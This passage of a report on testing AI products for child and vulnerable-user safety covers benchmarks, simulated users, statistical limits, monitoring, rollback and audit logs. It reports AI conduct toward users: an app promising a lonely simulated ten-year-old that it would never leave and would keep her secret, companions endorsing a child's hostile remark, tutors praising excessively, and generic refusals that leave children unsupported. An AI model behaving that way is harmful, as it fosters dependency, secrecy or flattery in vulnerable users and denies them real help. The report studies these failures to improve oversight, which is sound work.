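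Failures can also take time to appear within one conversation. In *CompanionSafe*, 9.8 percent of conversations with a single exchange contained unsafe behavior, compared with 28.1 percent of those with seven. But a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.8 percent chance of being unsafe, about 51 percent of the seven-exchange conversations would have contained an unsafe reply (1 − 0.902⁷). The result supports running longer tests, but it doesn't show that the models behaved worse as conversations went on. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke particular failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

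### Changing only the user's age or condition

A paired test changes one fact about the user and keeps everything else the same. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, asked 13 models 500 questions in three ways. One question was whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy. The first version gave no sign that a child was asking, the second mentioned a school friend's funny-looking drawing, and the third included instructions to the model saying that the user was aged 7 to 11. They scored how safe and suitable the answers were for a child on a five-point scale. Scores rose by 0.89 points when the wording implied a child and by 1.67 when the instructions gave the age.

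KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety, found the same thing on a larger set of models. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning*, reports that all 32 scored higher, by an average of 26 points, when the user was identified as a child. Evidently, models can adjust to children to some extent but don't do so by default. Part of the gap comes from the test design, though, because the judge graded every answer as if a child had asked, even when nothing indicated that the user was a child. This fairly measures the answers an unidentified child would get, but it judges the models harshly for missing something they couldn't have detected.

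Some differences between the two answers in a pair are appropriate. An explanation of where babies come from should change when the user is seven, but advice to skip a social event should not become far more common just because the user is autistic, as it did in the test by Wohn and colleagues. Testers should therefore write down beforehand which differences they want, ideally with help from people in the group concerned.

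*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. Advice to skip breakfast, for instance, is harmless to most people but can be dangerous to someone who takes insulin. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by having three leading models of the time answer adults' questions about health and money, and using a language model as a judge to rate the answers' safety. The judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7 (safe) when it had no information about the user, but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user. The gap did not fully close when users mentioned the facts about themselves that people say they would disclose. The researchers had not formally checked the judge's ratings against human ratings,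 so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

None of these paired tests follows a system as it adapts. To do that, testers could start with two identical copies, give both the same thirty sessions, and tell only one that the user has dementia. If the copies differ more in the last session than in the first, the diagnosis has probably affected what the system learned. Copies can also grow different by chance, so the testers would need many pairs, including some in which neither copy is told about dementia. Such a test could reveal a system that targets a small group of users while treating everyone else well.

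### What the benchmarks measure

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts. Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3 percent of them, the lowest failure rate in recent child-safety testing, and GPT-5.4 failed 58 percent. The 2.3 percent figure alone would mislead a parent, because only four of the twelve categories concern a child who is using the AI. The other eight concern people who want to use it to harm children. Claude Fable 5 did much worse in some of the four categories about child users, failing 26 percent of the prompts about replacing a therapist and 17 percent of those about emotional dependency.

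The benchmark also cannot detect coldness. A system that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" would pass 99.9 percent of the time. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues leave excessive refusal to other tests, which is reasonable if companies run them. Arif and colleagues lower the score for a refusal that gives a child no guidance. In their five-turn conversations with simulated children, answers got worse mainly because some models gave generic refusals and became less supportive. Harmful content contributed less to the decline.

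Most benchmarks test models, but children use apps, which add their own instructions and filters. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* covers 11 apps in their default settings. The apps failed in 47 percent of 1,144 conversations with a simulated child. One app promised a lonely simulated ten-year-old that it would never leave and would keep her secret. The apps had looked safer based on their filters and parental controls than they were in conversation. KORA ran only four conversations per risk in each app, so the result for a single risk in a single app is rough.

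| Test | Size | Measure | Result | More than one session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | 500 prompts, 7 models | Unacceptable replies | 2.3% to 58% | No |
| Arif and colleagues | 500 questions, 13 models | Suitability for a child, 1 to 5 | 2.7 to 3.3 with no sign of a child, above 3.8 with age given | No |
| Herlin | 32 models, 25 risks | Safety score | Median 75% for Anthropic, 55% for OpenAI, 13% for Mistral | No |
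| KORA | 11 apps, 1,144 conversations | Failed conversations | 47% | No |
| *CompanionSafe* | 1,300 settings, 10 models | Unsafe conversations of seven exchanges | 5.4% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 57.9% (Qwen3-32B) | No |
| Kempermann and colleagues | 3 models, health and money advice | Safety, 1 to 7 | About 5, or 3 for highly vulnerable users | No |
| Guo and colleagues | 5 models, 5 memory systems | Harmful requests fulfilled | 16% to 244% more with memory | Only as stored memories |
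| Shen and colleagues | 432 trials, 6 models | Safety, 0 to 4 | Averages from 2.6 to 3.2 by age group | Yes, 30 days |

Only one of these eight tests runs for more than one session, and none covers a system that updates its policy for each user, as the robot Kiwi did. The earlier benchmarks of 2025 were even narrower. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and Afroogh, 2025), for example, scored how well models refused 200 hostile prompts in two age bands. The company apgard planned to release a benchmark that tracks warning signs over time around the end of 2026.

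Language models do most of the scoring, which is another source of error. In CAREBench, the automated graders agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate, so a small difference between two models' scores is a poor reason for a school to buy one over the other.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

Simulation avoids exposing real children to conversations that might hurt them, and it can cover a month of use in an afternoon. It is much less clear that simulated children behave like real ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) found that models were less safe with younger simulated users, but that finding depends on how realistic the simulation was. People who rated 100 messages from Arif and colleagues' simulated child judged 70 percent clearly childlike, 26 percent childlike with minor problems,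 and 4 percent not childlike. It is also easier to imitate a nine-year-old for one message than for a month. Shen and colleagues had experts help choose which models would play the users, but did not compare the resulting behavior with that of real children.

Simulated users differ from real adults in ways that can distort tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks that involved working with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and rarely frustrated or unclear. They also gave more positive feedback, which is a concern when testing whether a system flatters people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. This happened even when the real users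 were Americans, whom language models might be expected to imitate best.

There seem to be no comparable checks for simulated users who are autistic or have dementia. Wohn and colleagues cite research in which language models relied on stereotypes to create autistic characters. A system could therefore pass a test with a stereotyped simulation and fail with an actual autistic user. Dementia is hard to simulate because a language model normally has access to the whole conversation. It can repeat "What day is it?" when instructed, but somebody has to decide when the simulated person forgets, what they still remember, and how they change by evening.

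Researchers could check a simulation against a result they already have. For example, they could repeat the four-week ChatGPT trial of 981 people, this time with simulated adults, and see whether the heaviest users again end up lonelier. A simulation that cannot reproduce the trial's results is a poor guide to what would happen to a child.

### What it means to find no harm

Trials with people avoid the problem of simulation, but they are usually too small to rule out rare harms. Suppose 17 children, the number in the Kiwi study, use a robot and none is seriously harmed. If the true rate of serious harm is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁷. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this result is

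p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

At 95 percent confidence, the robot could seriously harm up to about 16 percent of children. To lower that upper limit to 1 percent, researchers would need to test it with about 300 children and find no serious harm to any of them.

Automated tests can be much larger. If 3,000 independent test conversations contain no violation, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.1 percent on the violation rate. A popular chatbot may have a million conversations in a morning, and at that rate about 1,000 of them would contain violations.

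| Cases with no harm or violation | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This limit assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 3,000 conversations come from 100 simulated children with 30 conversations each, and each child's conversations tend to go the same way, the test is closer to 100 cases than to 3,000. The limit could then be as high as 3 percent.

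The limit also applies only to the mix of users in the test. If 2 percent of them are especially easy to influence, only 60 of the 3,000 conversations involve such a person, and the violation rate for this group could be almost 5 percent. Testers who want the 0.1 percent limit for this group need 3,000 conversations with its members. All these figures describe the tested version, so they become less informative as the system keeps changing.

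A trial should also protect its participants while it runs. Their right to withdraw is a weak safeguard if the product makes them want to stay. *How AI Companionship Develops* recommends that the chatbot in a study monitor for harmful reliance, alert the researchers immediately, and guide the participant toward stopping if the risk gets too high.

### A monitor for one person

No test can cover every way a system might adapt, so someone has to keep monitoring it after release. Ding and colleagues propose a framework for systems with personal baselines, detection of dependency and reversible adaptation, but they do not present a tested monitor. The following design is one way to build such a monitor.

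For the first four weeks, the system runs with its learning and memory switched off. This baseline period shows how the person uses the system before it adapts to them, and provides a saved version to return to.

The monitor can look for signs in the system's behavior, such as how often a tutor praises a child or how easy its questions have become, or in the person's behavior, such as late-night use or fewer mentions of other people. It should rely on the system's behavior where it can, because counting a tutor's compliments reveals little about a child's private life.

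Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl uses a chatbot after 10 p.m. for an average of 40 minutes a week, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The monitor could raise an alert if she passes 70 minutes, two standard deviations above her average, two weeks in a row.

The baseline should stay fixed, like the starting point for a cap on total change. If her late-night use grows by 5 percent a week, comparing it with a fixed baseline would trigger an alert after 13 weeks, while comparing it with one that moved with her use might never do so. For someone with dementia, the baseline would need occasional updates, and each update would need the same approvals as a new starting point for the cap.

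**Review.** A person looks at the alert before anything else happens, starting with the numbers. Most signs have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| More use late at night | School vacation | Is she tired during the day? |
| Fewer mentions of other people | She now uses it mostly for homework | Does she see her friends as often? |
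| More praise | She is doing better | Have her answers improved as well? |
| Easier questions | She has been ill | Did the level go back up afterward? |

If the numbers remain worrying, the reviewer can ask the girl and her parents, and only then ask to read some of the conversations.

False alarms would be common without the two-week rule. If weekly use follows a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of users pass the threshold in any week by chance. Among 10,000 users, that is roughly 230 false alarms a week for one sign, and about 1,100 people flagged if the monitor tracks five independent signs. Requiring two weeks in a row cuts false alarms for one sign to about five a week. The real figure would be higher, because four weeks is a short time to learn someone's habits and a vacation can keep thousands of children up late for two weeks at once. Comparing each child with similar users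 would remove some of these alarms.

A monitor is also a form of surveillance. To protect privacy, it could run on the child's own device, keep weekly counts instead of conversations, and delete the counts after a few months. An autistic adult should be able to refuse it altogether. A monitor that tracked what a child said about her friends from month to month might conflict with New York's new limit on memory, although a company could argue that the limit applies only to the chatbot.

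It is also unknown whether such monitors would help. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had built few of the safeguards they proposed and tested even fewer. The tests often measured technical performance, such as accuracy, instead of protection from harm. Even a monitor that accurately detected sleepless teenagers could fail to help them if nobody knew how to respond.

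### Returning to an earlier version

The mildest response to a confirmed problem is to pause learning, so that the system stays as it is while people decide what to do. If its behavior is already harmful, they can restore an earlier copy. The policy and the memories should be saved separately. If a tutor has learned to praise too much, people can then restore its earlier policy without erasing what it remembers about the child.

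Restoring a system's earlier version in full could cause new problems. A robot that reverts to its January version may give a woman with dementia games that she could manage then but that are too hard for her now. Her caregiver might want to restore its earlier tone of voice but keep the easier games. Restoring a system also doesn't undo its effects on the user. A boy whose tutoring system has spent months telling him he is brilliant may find the earlier version unkind.

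Unless there is immediate danger, the system could return to its earlier behavior over about two weeks. If it has been encouraging a teenager to hurt himself, it should stop at once, and someone should be with him when it does. If a user grieves over the change, a parent or caregiver should explain it, because the companion may be the wrong one to offer comfort. One of only three CAREBench prompts that all seven models failed was about grief after a model update.

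### Logs that can explain a change

An outside group reported that Google's AI search had failed child-safety tests, and Google said it could not recreate the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Both sides could have been honest, because the same question can produce a different answer each time. A log of the original answers would have settled which answers the system gave, but an auditor needs more than a log to find out why it gave them.

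| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and settings | Did the company change the system? |
| Memories the model read before each reply | Did an earlier conversation influence the reply? |
| The policy's estimates before and after each session | Did the system learn this behavior? |
| Each reward and the measurements behind it | What taught the system to do it? |
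| Proposals that the shield blocked | Is the policy drifting toward forbidden actions? |
| Approvals, with names and dates | Did a person allow the change? |

Suppose a tutoring robot has dropped from level 4 to level 2 in six weeks, and the parents want to know why. The log shows no approval from the teacher and no fall in the child's scores, but the robot began recording distress twice as often on March 3, the day the company updated its camera software. The auditor reruns the learning from the stored data without the extra distress readings, and the robot stays at level 4, so the update is the likely cause. The rerun cannot show how the child would have reacted to six more weeks of harder questions.

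Chatbots are harder to rerun because their replies vary. An auditor could take the context that produced a troubling reply and generate a new reply 100 times with a certain memory included and 100 times without it. If similar replies appear 40 times with the memory and twice without, the memory probably contributed. Shen and colleagues use a quicker method, in which a language model reads back through the conversations to find the earliest reply that led to a later harm. In their example, a companion chatbot goes along with a child's hostile remark on day 2 and says something openly harmful on day 5. This method is good for finding possible causes, but they still need to be tested with a rerun.

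A complete log is also a record of everything a child has confided. The company could keep the numbers for several years but delete the conversations after a few months, unless the family asks for them or a reviewer has found a problem. The company should not be able to edit the log unnoticed, so it could give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's entries, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them.

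Outsiders currently have little access to such records. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymized usage data, because independent researchers cannot see when children become distressed or how their reliance grows. *Who Owns The Robot?*, by Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, describes workshops where people asked how they could know that a wellbeing robot was safe. It notes that commercial auditing is much less developed for robots than for software. Families should also be able to keep their own copy of the log, because the only record could be lost if a company closes as suddenly as Moxie's maker did.
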